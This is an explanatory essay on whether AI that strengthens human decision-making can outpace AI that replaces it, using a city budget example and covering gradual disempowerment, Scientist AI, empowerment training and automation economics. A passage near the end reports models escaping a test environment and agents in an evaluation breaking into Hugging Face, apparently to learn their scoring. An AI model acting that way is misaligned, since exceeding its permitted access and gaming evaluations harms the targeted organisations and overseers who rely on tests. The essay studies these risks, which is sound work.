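# The race between AI that amplifies human agency and AI that displaces it

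## What are agency-amplifying and agency-displacing AI, and how do they compete?

Agency-amplifying AI is AI that people build or use to understand, decide or coordinate better while keeping the decision themselves. Agency-displacing AI is AI that people build or use so that a decision or task no longer needs a person. The distinction is part of a debate about how AI will affect human influence in the long run. Some researchers expect people to hand over so many decisions that they end up with little say over the economy, culture and state they live in. Some, often the same ones, hope that AI tools for forecasting, fact-checking, negotiation or public deliberation will strengthen human judgment. The two kinds of AI are in a race because these tools could prevent the loss of influence only if they strengthen human judgment early enough.

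A city budget shows the difference between AI that amplifies human agency and AI that displaces it. Suppose one AI system reads a city's accounts and shows council members a range of budgets with the likely consequences of each, such as how much closing a library saves, how many residents lose a bus route, and how large the debt will be in ten years. The members then debate and vote. Another system reads the same accounts and sets each department's budget, and the city spends accordingly. The second arrangement is delegation, which means handing a task or decision to an AI system that carries it out without a person deciding each step. Both systems may run on the same underlying model, and the second may well produce the better budget.

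### Agency, alone and together

Agency here means the ability of people, alone or together, to take meaningful action that shapes the world around them. In *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), computer scientist Joyce Chai and philosopher Peter Railton list seven capacities involved in agency, including representing one's surroundings, having goals, planning, learning and acting without outside control. They treat each as a matter of degree. They also note that an organized group of agents can itself be an agent. For example, a council can pass a budget, which no member can do alone.

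Individual agency can grow while collective agency shrinks. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the American research institute RAND, says in its interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that AI has in many ways increased his own agency, because he can now write apps and build simulations. His research is about how collective agency could shrink at the same time.

That research borrows from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) uses the concept of decisive coalitions, which are groups whose agreement is enough to settle an outcome. Any five members of the nine-member council can decide an outcome, so there are 126 smallest decisive coalitions, all made up of humans. The paper describes three ways AI can change such an arrangement, and each can happen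 to the council.

The first is disenfranchisement, in which fewer people decide. If the council leaves the budget to software and a committee of three, two people who agree can settle it. The second is AI enfranchisement, in which the system becomes part of the winning groups. If its draft stands unless six members vote it down, six members can still overrule the system, but it needs only four on its side to win. The last is agenda control, in which the system picks which budgets the members see. It has no vote, and the 126 groups stay the same.

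The contrast between the two budget systems is less clear when the advisory system controls the agenda. If it shows the nine members five budgets that all close the library, they can vote freely on everything except the library, and they may never learn that a sixth budget existed. The advisory system therefore amplifies agency only as long as the members can find out what it left out and ask for it. Because this depends on the setting, the same product can amplify agency in one city but not in another.

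Moon and Boudreaux also define an end point, at which a single smallest coalition is decisive for every choice. In the city, that coalition would be the budget system alone, deciding every line of the accounts. Boudreaux gives RAND three reasons why people might not regain control: the AI systems would have to return the power, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from every process that relies on it would be costly and complicated. This makes the competition lopsided, because delegation is easier to adopt than to reverse. A council that uses the advisory system can switch to delegation at next year's meeting. After ten years of delegation, with the budget office closed and its staff retired, switching back would take much longer.

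The two kinds of AI compete first for the same decisions, since a city that lets one system set the figures has little use for another that explains them. Delegation does have benefits. Chai and Railton give the example of a driverless taxi, which would be useless if the rider had to specify every turn. The taxi needs autonomy to be convenient, but that same autonomy reduces human control.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

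*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest explanation of how many reasonable acts of delegation could add up to a catastrophe. The term means the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation step by step, without any AI revolt. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted a version as a position paper, titled *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. It argues from history and incentives and has no experimental evidence.

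The argument starts from the observation that two kinds of ties keep large institutions serving people tolerably well. Some are explicit, such as voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. Others are implicit and exist because institutions need people. A city council listens to residents because they vote, but also because the city depends on taxes from people who work, and because clerks, police officers and bus drivers can refuse an order or move away. Kulveit and colleagues think the implicit ties may matter more, and that people underrate them because nobody has ever seen a society without them.

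AI removes the need for human labor. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, so people could move to other work. A system that matches people at nearly all cognitive work leaves them nowhere to move. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose to competitors that don't, and people stop training for jobs they expect to vanish, which speeds up their replacement. Once people are no longer needed, the explicit ties weaken too, since replaceable workers have no leverage when they strike. Where institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems will pursue those rewards more effectively than humans did.

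People influence what the economy produces by spending what they earn. In the US, consumer spending makes up around 70% of gross domestic product (GDP), and around 60% of GDP goes to labour. If wages dwindle, people might still live comfortably on dividends or state payments while influencing a smaller share of economic decisions, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In the absolute form, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can no longer afford necessities.

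The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them, so an ideology that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them. Software that writes, spreads and reads text could remove that limit. The one concrete example is "Sydney", an erratic and sometimes hostile persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted its outbursts, newspapers covered them, and the coverage entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies now adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues concede that the harm was small.

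Finally, states have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and have often granted schooling and political rights in return. An automated police force does not refuse orders, and it may predict a protest well enough to stop it. This takes away the last resort of people who have lost their other means of influence.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state may not keep each other in check, because whichever is stronger can shape the others. If the state taxes AI companies and pays the proceeds to citizens, for instance, this only moves the problem from the economy to the state. Residents who live on payments from the city no longer fund it, so they lose one way of influencing the council, which gains influence over them. The companies can also spend their profits on lobbying and on swaying public opinion.

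The best-supported part of this argument is the historical claim that governments that depended on their people tended to make concessions to them. Kulveit and colleagues do not measure how much of people's influence over government today rests on that dependence. If it rests mostly on votes, courts and habits, people could keep governing even if they stopped working.

Their remedies fall into four groups: measuring the loss, limiting AI's influence, strengthening human influence, and research on how a whole society of people and machines could stay tied to human interests. They expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because a limit that costs money invites evasion and a country that adopts one alone falls behind. For strengthening human influence they list:

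- democratic processes that are faster, more representative and harder to subvert;
- a requirement that AI systems or their outputs be understandable to people, in law and science for example;
- AI delegates that argue for a person's interests and keep pace with automated competitors;
- institutions that hold up even when people are economically obsolete;
- tools for forecasting, cooperation and collective bargaining;
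- research on how people relate to large systems of many interacting agents.

Several of these are empowerment tools, which are products meant to amplify agency. The AI delegate is harder to classify, because a resident who has one negotiate over bus routes no longer does the negotiating. Kulveit and colleagues treat how to distinguish beneficial augmentation from harmful displacement as an open research question. They also acknowledge that, even with everything on the list, "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

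### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing AI to oil. It argues that once states and large companies can get their work from AI, they lose the incentive to invest in ordinary people. On this view, a government builds schools because educated citizens pay more tax, or because citizens can remove it from office. A rentier state, which lives on income from a natural resource, has less need for that tax, and sometimes its citizens cannot remove it.

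Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries drew slightly more than 8,000 dollars per person in resource income between 1995 and 2014, and in each, one autocrat had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell from 263 to 109. Resource income therefore lets a ruler choose whether to neglect the population. Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil because oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, and because an oil state still needs people to staff its offices and army. They suggest watching where public money comes from. In the city, the sign would be a budget that relies mainly on taxes from one data centre.

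Research on the resource curse supports a narrower claim than the essays make, which is that unearned income helps autocrats stay in power but has much less effect on settled democracies. Ross's review, *Politics of the resource curse*, finds robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more durable, though seemingly only since the 1970s. Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* suggests that the political curse may exist only in certain periods and places, and points out that the United States and Canada grew rich partly on resources and stayed democratic. *The Intelligence Curse* cites a finding that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic escaped the damage. The evidence also favours having institutions in place before the money arrives. Norway, whose sovereign wealth fund is worth more than 300,000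 dollars per citizen, had a working democracy and a clean civil service before its first oil well.

Drago and Laine differ from Kulveit and colleagues about who ends up in charge. The essays mostly describe human owners holding power, at least for a while, whereas *Gradual Disempowerment* takes seriously the possibility that power may pass to AI systems and to processes nobody steers. A commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* at the forum LessWrong thought both worries came too late, because an AI able to run the entire economy would already be dangerous enough to kill people, and lost jobs would be the lesser problem. Drago and Laine expect slower progress, spread over several competing actors; otherwise, their programme would have no time to work. It has three parts: avert AI catastrophes, so that fear does not drive governments to centralize the technology; diffuse AI to ordinary people,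 beginning with systems that augment them; and make institutions more democratic.

### An older hope

The idea of machines that leave decisions to people is about as old as interactive computing. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, described a partnership in which people set the goals, choose the criteria and judge the results, while computers do the routine work that prepares the way. The advisory budget system closely matches this description, although Licklider saw the partnership as a stage, after which machines would outdo people. Douglas Engelbart turned the idea into a research programme in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom added timing with differential technological development, which means speeding up protective or beneficial technologies relative to dangerous ones. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum,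 presented a popular version of Bostrom's idea, called d/acc, in his essay "My techno-optimism" (2023) and returned to it in "d/acc: one year later" (2025). The d stands for defence and decentralization, among other things. Drago and Laine take their version from Buterin.

### What winning would require

For an empowerment tool to win its part of the race, four conditions have to hold.

1. The tool must be possible. A system that projects the effect of a bus cut ten years ahead has to be right often enough to improve the vote.
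2. Someone must build it, which means that someone must pay for it.
3. People must adopt it. The council has to keep using it late in the evening, when accepting ready-made figures would be quicker.
4. People must use it together to effect. Nine members who each understand the budget better still have to agree on one, and the city has to carry it out.

Each condition must be met before people lose the matching influence. A council that merely ratifies another system's decisions gains nothing from an excellent forecasting tool and has little reason to buy one. The deadline differs from decision to decision. People may keep their say over school budgets long after they have lost it over electricity trading, so there are many races, and the result could be mixed.

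It is hard to tell which kind of AI is ahead. As the forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out, figures on AI use do not separate empowering from disempowering uses. For example, people who let AI write all their code have not necessarily lost any power that matters. Some critics doubt that better tools are the right kind of answer. Even Drago and Laine, who want such tools and propose several, do not expect the fourth condition to be met in time. They write in *The Intelligence Curse* that AI will probably replace labour before it transforms anything else, and that neither the technology for large-scale coordination nor the institutions to use it will be ready when the curse begins to take effect.

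## Can one kind be built without the other?

Developers can separate amplifying AI from displacing AI when they design a product, and institutions can separate them through rules, but the underlying models are mostly the same. The two kinds could differ at five levels, and the city budget shows how well the distinction holds at each.

1. The base model is the general model that a product runs on. There is almost no distinction here, since both budget systems can share one.
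2. The training objective is what training rewards the model for. Researchers have designed objectives that favour amplification, but a city could still use the resulting model to replace its treasurer.
3. The product design settles whether the software displays a budget or carries it out. The distinction is clear here, though a developer can reverse it with a small change.
4. The way of use is what council members do with the product. They may compare five budgets for an evening or approve the top one unread, and the software is identical in both cases.
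5. The institution sets the rules about who decides. The distinction can hold most firmly here, because a rule that only the council may pass a budget applies to every model and product the city buys.

### One model for both

The overlap between AI tools and AI agents predates language models. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, quotes a definition by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In his definition, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would score best on some measure. The tool then shows the user the result, while the agent carries out the action. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver is free to ignore. Karnofsky found this reassuring, because programmers who can separate the two steps can always stop after the first. But it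 also means that almost all the difficult work is in the step that tools and agents share.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that a language model which has only learned how texts continue has no goals of its own, but software around it can turn it into an agent. The software writes a goal into the prompt and carries out whatever action the model proposes. Narrow models are safer in this respect, since a model that only reads X-rays cannot run a city. But a tool for public deliberation needs a general model, because residents may raise any subject.

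### Training a model that only predicts

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wants to separate the two kinds of AI in training. He and his colleagues trace the danger of AI agents to how developers train them. Models first learn to imitate people, who have goals, and reinforcement learning then rewards them for reaching results. The researchers propose an alternative, Scientist AI, that would only estimate how likely statements are to be true.

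Scientist AI's design follows from a division of agency into three "pillars": intelligence, affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness (a preference for one outcome over another, as when a chess program prefers winning to losing). Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI system needs all three to be dangerous in the way they fear. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence but can do almost nothing except report a probability, and it has no preferred outcome.

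The system has two components. A world model proposes theories that could explain the data and gives each a weight, which rises with how well the theory fits and falls exponentially with its length. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory)

Suppose two theories explain the city's accounts equally well and equally briefly, but one implies a 90% chance that a proposed budget will bankrupt the city and the other implies 10%. Scientist AI would report the average, 50%. A model trained in the ordinary way might adopt either theory and report its figure with confidence. Since nobody can list every theory, a neural network has to approximate the weighted average of their predictions.

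*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) adds a formal safety argument with two main requirements. First, the training data must keep claims apart from facts. If a company declares its product safe, for example, the system records that the company said so and treats the product's safety as an open question (*AI Safety*, 2026). Second, training must never depend on what happens after people act on a prediction, so the predictor cannot be rewarded because its forecast that a library will close helped to close it. The paper proves that, under stated assumptions, training has only a small chance of producing a dangerous predictor. Such a predictor would have to underestimate harm across many questions in a coordinated way, and nothing in the training pushes it towards that pattern.

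The proof depends on assumptions, including that dangerous predictors are rare among all possible ones. The paper argues for this, but it can't be observed. The paper also lists requirements for separating claims from facts but doesn't supply a finished algorithm. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes Scientist AI as an architectural bet and notes that most attempts at safety by design differ greatly from the standard way of building leading models. LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit that Bengio founded to build the system, received a grant of C$300 million, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (September 2026). According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

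Even a perfect Scientist AI would not ensure that people keep making decisions. Bengio and colleagues concede that a user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out the answers with other software and feeding back the results. For example, a city could ask it each morning which payments a prudent treasurer would make, and have a program make them. This would replace the treasurer even though the model has no goals of its own. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that its guarantees "do not preclude" such uses. In the design it describes, separate code that people can audit takes any actions, and a guardrail withholds answers that look too risky.

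The first planned product is a guardrail that would watch other companies' agents and block actions that seem likely to cause harm. That would make delegation safer, and a city that trusts the guardrail would have one less reason to keep its treasurer. Scientist AI addresses the danger of AI systems with goals of their own, but gradual disempowerment can happen even if AI systems have no such goals.

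### Training for the user's empowerment

A more direct approach is to train a model so that its user ends up with more influence, which requires a way to measure influence. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, start from a definition that Klyubin and colleagues proposed in 2005. Empowerment is the maximum mutual information between a person's actions and the resulting states:

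E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s), with the maximum taken over p(a | s)

Here s is the current state, A is the person's next few actions and S′ is the state they lead to. Mutual information, I, measures in bits how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the resulting state. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose among the available actions.

Suppose the council can reliably bring about any of eight budgets. Once we know its vote, we know the result, so the mutual information equals the uncertainty before the vote. That uncertainty is greatest when all eight are equally likely, which gives log₂ 8 = 3 bits. An assistant that leaves the council only two of the eight cuts its empowerment to log₂ 2 = 1 bit. A tool that finds more workable budgets, bringing the total to 32, raises it to 5 bits. Empowerment also depends on reliability, so it is zero if two budgets remain and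 the finance office carries out one at random whatever the vote.

The formula leaves out things people care about. Thirty-two budgets that differ only in the colour of the bus stops count for more than eight that differ on schools, debt and policing. A council that doesn't understand its options gets the same score as one that does. The formula also covers only one actor at a time, so it misses cases where one person gains options at another's expense.

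Ellis and colleagues applied the idea to programming assistants, which often write a long block of code that begins well and then guesses wrongly about something the programmer had yet to decide. Their method, called Empower, trains an assistant to write the predictable part and stop. It has four steps:

1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
2. Use a language model to estimate the probability of the text that actually followed.
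3. Keep the longest stretch of that text whose surprise, defined as −log₂ of its probability, stays below a threshold η.
4. Train the assistant to write that stretch and then stop.

With η = 0.32, the value used in the simulations, a stretch needs a probability above 80%. With η = 4, the value used in the study with people, it needs only a little over 6%. For a stretch of twelve tokens (words or pieces of words), that still means about 79% per token on average.

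Predictability is related to empowerment because the mutual information between a programmer's next token and the later program cannot exceed the uncertainty about that token. A predictable token therefore gives the programmer little influence, but an unpredictable token may also give little. The name of a variable may be hard to predict and change nothing, yet the assistant would stop for it as it would for a decision that shapes the whole program.

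In simulations that used another language model as the programmer, the method raised success on hard coding problems by an average of 192% over a conventionally fine-tuned assistant. A language model also generated the training programs. Ellis and colleagues then ran a double-blind study with 18 people. Each participant worked alone on one of two Python problems for 25 minutes, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. The baseline assistant was an untrained model that could suggest at most 20 tokens at a time.

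| Measure | Empower | Baseline | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% | 0.015 |
| Participants who found it more relevant | 61% | 39% | 0.240 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% | 0.0002 |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 | 0.0118 |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 | – |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 | – |

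Programmers liked an assistant that interrupts less and stops sooner, although they still rejected about eleven of every twelve suggestions. It is harder to tell from preferences and acceptance rates whether they gained control over the finished program. All the experiments used competitive programming problems, which have a fixed right answer and leave few of the design choices the method is supposed to protect. The baseline was also another autocomplete tool, whereas in 2026 an empowering assistant has to compete with agents that write the whole program.

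The objective has another weakness, which grows as models improve. The better a model predicts a programmer, the more text falls below the threshold and the less she has left to write. Ellis and colleagues foresee assistants that automatically take actions the user would predictably have taken. Under this principle, an assistant would set the budget for a council that has passed nearly the same one ten years in a row.

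### Dividing the work between people and software

Drago and Laine would separate the two kinds of AI through product design. The Intelligence Curse breaks agency into goals, situational awareness, planning, implementation and actions, and proposes systems that each do some of these, with people or other systems doing the rest. In the city, the council would set the goals, software would track the accounts and draft plans, and staff would carry out the plan the council chose. Drago and Laine compare the human role to a chief executive's, which is useful even though someone else in the company is better at each of the executive's tasks. They also draw on the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that much of the knowledge an economy runs on is local and unwritten, which favours leaving control spread among many people.

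Drago and Laine concede that splitting agency up may be "eventually uncompetitive", and their hope for the meantime rested on long tasks being among the things AI did worst. They relied on METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete by how long those tasks take skilled humans. On the trend at the time, it would be almost seven years before systems could complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) put the doubling time for METR's 80% measure at 4.2 months, compared with METR's own earlier long-run figure of about seven months. At the faster rate, the wait would shrink from almost seven years to roughly four. The proposal can still work as a design, but it would be useful for less time than Drago and Laine expected.

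A divided product also depends on people doing their part. Gwern observes that users check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it, and that drivers who follow satellite navigation lose the skill to correct it. A council member who approves every draft unread still formally sets the goals and makes the final decision. Developers can't ensure that she reads the drafts, and a product that forced her to spend an hour on each one would probably lose customers to one that didn't.

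Institutions can at least determine who has authority. Drago and Laine want governments to ban AI systems from owning assets or shares, sitting on boards or serving as senior executives, before companies are tempted to appoint them. A city could likewise require a council vote to approve its budget. Unlike a training objective, such a rule still applies after a change of model or supplier. But it cannot make council members read what they vote on, so protecting human agency requires both the rule and members who use AI without handing it their judgment.

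### Do agents win anyway?

Gwern argues that people who use AI only as a tool will lose to people who use AI agents, for two reasons. The first is economic. By Amdahl's law, speeding up some steps of a process helps less and less when another step cannot get faster. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading decision, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed. As software improves, the supervisor becomes the bottleneck and then a source of errors.

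Chess followed this path in "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among moves their programs suggested. By about 2007, players were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, even slips of the mouse. Today people mainly help to prepare openings.

Chess favours Gwern's argument, however, because everyone agrees on what counts as winning. Council members disagree about what makes a good budget, and settling that disagreement is a large part of their job. Even if software forecasts the debt better than they do, their vote does more than delay the decision. The economic argument is strongest where the goal is fixed and speed matters, as in trading, and weakest where people are still deciding what they want.

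Gwern's other reason is that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to compute will learn more from the same resources than one that can't. An agent can also refrain from acting, so in principle it can do anything a tool can. But many of the things Gwern counts as actions take no decision away from a user. One of his examples is attention, which lets a neural network concentrate on some parts of its input. A budget adviser could use attention to read the accounts without taking over the vote on the budget. Bengio and colleagues also dispute that good experiments require an agent, since a system could derive them from probabilities alone.

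The agents of 2026 support Gwern's economic argument more than his argument about intelligence. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (2026) estimated that the tasks an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completes half the time are 16 hours long or more, around the limit of what METR can measure reliably. Agents are now capable enough to compete with tools for long pieces of work, although this doesn't show what buyers will pay for human involvement. Comparing the intelligence of agents and tools would require a pure predictor on the scale of the leading models, and LawZero has yet to demonstrate one.

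Recent agents also raise doubts about whether developers can choose to build a tool at all. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that engineers cannot make AI docile at will, because training for effectiveness also produces drive. It cites o1, an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. In a much larger case in July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the evaluation scored them. These cases do not show that every capable model behaves this way, but they do show that calling a product a tool offers little protection when its training has rewarded results. This is the best argument for working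 on the training objective.

A well-behaved tool may also lead to delegation. *Tools want to become agents* points out that when someone asks a tool for the best plan, the tool itself is an unusually effective resource to include in that plan. If a council asks its advisory system for the cheapest way to run the budget office, the correct answer may be to let the system run it.

In 2025, the startup Mechanize made the most sweeping claim, that full automation is technologically determined. If so, building tools first cannot change where the economy ends up. Agents' progress since then is consistent with that claim, but equally consistent with slower or partial automation. Even if full automation is inevitable, building empowerment tools first could still help, because people who eventually lose their jobs to machines would benefit from having stronger institutions before that happens.

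### Does progress on tools speed up displacement?

*Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, considers whether speeding up useful AI applications also brings forward powerful AI in general. Forethought sees only two ways that automated negotiation tools could affect the pace of AI progress. They could add to the excitement about AI and attract investment, which would speed progress up, or they could draw talented people away from other AI work, which would slow it down. Forethought expects the net effect to be very small. Research automation is different because methods that automate one field can help to automate another. In such cases, Forethought would compare the benefit of having the tool earlier with how much better prepared the world would be if powerful AI came later.

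Displacement can speed up without general progress in AI, though. A negotiation tool that drafts compromises for residents to accept or reject becomes a negotiator if it is allowed to accept on their behalf, and the record of which compromises residents accepted is good training data for it. A tool can therefore have a large effect on its own field even if its effect on AI as a whole is negligible. The risk is smaller in activities where the purpose is to take part, such as a public meeting. Software could reach an agreement there for residents, but they would have little reason to feel bound by it.

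Work on safer ways of building AI could have more lasting effects, since later systems build on earlier ones. One example from Forethought is favouring language models inside readable software over agents trained as a single opaque system. Forethought also warns that such work may advance AI overall more than work on any one application would. Scientist AI carries this risk, because a better predictor would be useful to agents too. Bengio and colleagues would use Scientist AI mainly to accelerate science, guard against unsafe agents, and help build superintelligent AI more safely.

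## Which kind do buyers and investors pay for?

Developers can build AI that leaves decisions to people, but they need buyers for it. A firm that wants the same output at lower cost will often pay more for AI that replaces part of its staff than for AI that helps them. It may pay more for AI that helps them when an agent's mistakes are expensive to catch, or when better work brings in much more than the worker costs. Investors have funded both kinds. One company raised $480 million to build AI for collaboration before it had a product.

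### The buyer's calculation

Suppose a worker costs a firm $80,000 a year in wages, taxes and benefits. An AI assistant that raises her output by 20% is worth at most $16,000, because the firm could hire a second person one day a week for that money. An AI agent that does 60% of her work saves $48,000 in labour, or $38,000 if supervising it takes $10,000 worth of somebody's time. The agent's seller can charge more than twice as much as the assistant's. The assistant would have to raise her output by 47.5% (38,000 / 80,000) to be worth as much as the agent.

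This assumes that the agent's work is as good as hers, that the two products cost the same to run, and that the firm can turn saved hours into saved wages. A firm with five such workers could cut 60% of their hours by dismissing three of them. It would save $240,000 in wages and spend $50,000 on supervision, for a net gain of $190,000, or $38,000 per worker. A firm with only one such worker saves nothing unless she goes part-time or takes on other work.

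The calculation also assumes that the firm has a use for the extra output. If customers won't buy more, the assistant instead lets the firm do the same work with a sixth fewer people, which saves about $13,300 per worker. To match the agent, the assistant would then have to raise output per worker by about 90%, and the firm would need just over half its staff. Assistants can eliminate jobs too, although the remaining workers still make the decisions.

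Changing one number at a time shows when the assistant becomes the better buy.

| Number | In the example | Assistant is the better buy |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the work the agent does | 60% | below 32.5% |
| Supervision per year | $10,000 | above $32,000 |
| Extra yearly cost of the agent's computing and mistakes | $0 | above $22,000 |
| Yearly value of the worker's output, if the firm can sell more of it | $80,000 | above $190,000 |

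Mistakes can easily reach that level. If an agent adds a one-in-forty chance each year of a million-dollar error, the firm loses an average of $25,000 a year, which cancels the agent's advantage. The last row describes someone like a salesperson who costs $80,000 and brings in $200,000. Raising her output by 20% is worth $40,000, slightly more than the agent saves.

A firm with growing demand might still buy the agent instead of the assistant and move its staff to tasks the agent can't do. They would keep their jobs, but the agent would make decisions that people used to make.

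Computing costs are now large enough to matter to some buyers. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy McKinsey of 1,719 people at companies and other organizations, in which one in five said that operating costs had limited their organization's use of AI. The price per token has fallen, but organizations' token use has risen faster.

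### Why developers aim at automation

According to the economist Daron Acemoglu's theory of directed technical change, developers invent what they expect to sell at a profit. Inventions are more profitable when they help produce something expensive, and when many buyers can use them. Assistants can compete with agents on market size, since firms can use them in many jobs that agents cannot yet do.

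Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo later applied the theory to automation. In their model, developers choose between automating existing tasks and creating new tasks for people, and automation is more profitable when wages are high relative to the cost of machines. Automation can therefore slow itself by pushing wages down, which makes further automation less profitable. But this effect is weak if AI gets cheaper faster than wages fall.

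Taxes can push firms further towards automation. Suppose a person would do a task for $100 and software would do it for $110. If taxes add 25% to the cost of labour and 5% to the cost of software, the firm pays $125 for the person and $115.50 for the software, so it buys the software even though the person was cheaper before tax. Software that assists a worker doesn't bring the same tax saving, because the worker stays on the payroll. Acemoglu has argued that the US tax system favours automation in this way. The size of the effect depends on the country and on whether a firm would have automated the task anyway.

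*The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) gives further reasons that have less to do with prices. The title refers to Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. The trap is an economy in which people replaced by machines lack the power to improve their position. Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist, argues that technologists, managers and policy-makers are all tempted by machines that imitate humans. Researchers find human skills convenient to aim for because humans have already shown that they are possible. Managers can easily test a machine in place of a person on one task without changing the rest of the business. Labour is also the biggest cost in almost every company, and cutting it is often easier than finding new customers. Many investors also like businesses that can grow without hiring.

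A firm that automates a job doesn't pay for all the consequences either. When someone loses work, family, neighbours and public services bear part of the cost. Brynjolfsson concludes that an unregulated market will reward automation more than is good for society.

He also thinks many of these firms are passing up larger gains. If Daedalus, the craftsman of Greek legend, had automated every job in ancient Greece, people would have had free pots and tunics but no modern medicine. Most value created since then has come from new goods, and 60% of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. Median wages have risen more than tenfold since 1820, partly because an employer will pay more for a worker with a bulldozer than for one with a shovel. Entrepreneurs therefore have a reason to build tools for people, but a firm that wants quick results may choose the smaller, more certain saving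 from automation.

Brynjolfsson cites his own research with Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock, which found no occupation out of 950 in which machine learning could do every task. That finding predates the agents of 2026. It is also less reassuring than it seems, because in the example above the agent eliminated three jobs in five without doing all of anyone's work.

Critics doubt that the two kinds of technology are as distinct as Brynjolfsson suggests. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) calls the distinction between automation and augmentation vague and "empirically undertested", and puts the blame on the economic system that concentrates the gains from automation rather than on Turing's test. Amazon, one of Brynjolfsson's main examples, supports the complaint about vagueness. He presents it as a company that augmented bookselling instead of replacing cashiers with robots.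 Amazon gave customers a far larger choice of books, but it also took business from shops that employed cashiers. Whether that counts as augmentation depends on whether one considers the effect on customers or on cashiers. The argument about incentives still holds, because a manager can see a saving on wages without deciding how to classify the technology.

### Is a person in the loop worth paying for?

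Keeping a person involved could improve the work, which would give firms a commercial reason to choose amplifying AI. The buyer's calculation omits this possible benefit and counts supervision only as a cost.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experiments and compared each human-AI combination with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On average, the combinations did worse by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If scores follow a bell curve, this puts the average combination at about the 41st percentile of the better partner's scores.

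The average includes both gains and losses. Combining people with AI beat either alone when the people were better than the AI, but adding a person lowered performance when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues also found losses in decision-making tasks and significantly greater gains in content-creation tasks. The decision-making losses are a concern for empowerment tools, many of which are meant to help people decide.

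A competent person can make software's results worse. Suppose software correctly judges 90 of 100 invoices as valid or invalid, while an auditor working alone gets 80 right. She reviews the software's answers and overrules 12, correcting five mistakes and introducing seven, which leaves 88 correct. She does better with the software than alone, but a buyer who cares only about accuracy would do better without her. She is worth including only if she can tell when the software is wrong, which is harder than being right most of the time.

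If this pattern holds, a human reviewer will be worth her salary on fewer tasks as models improve. But the experiments predate today's agents, and they measure performance on tasks that researchers can score, whereas a city budget has no set of correct answers to score it against. A council may also want a person to sign off an invoice so that it can hold someone responsible, and accuracy scores don't measure that benefit.

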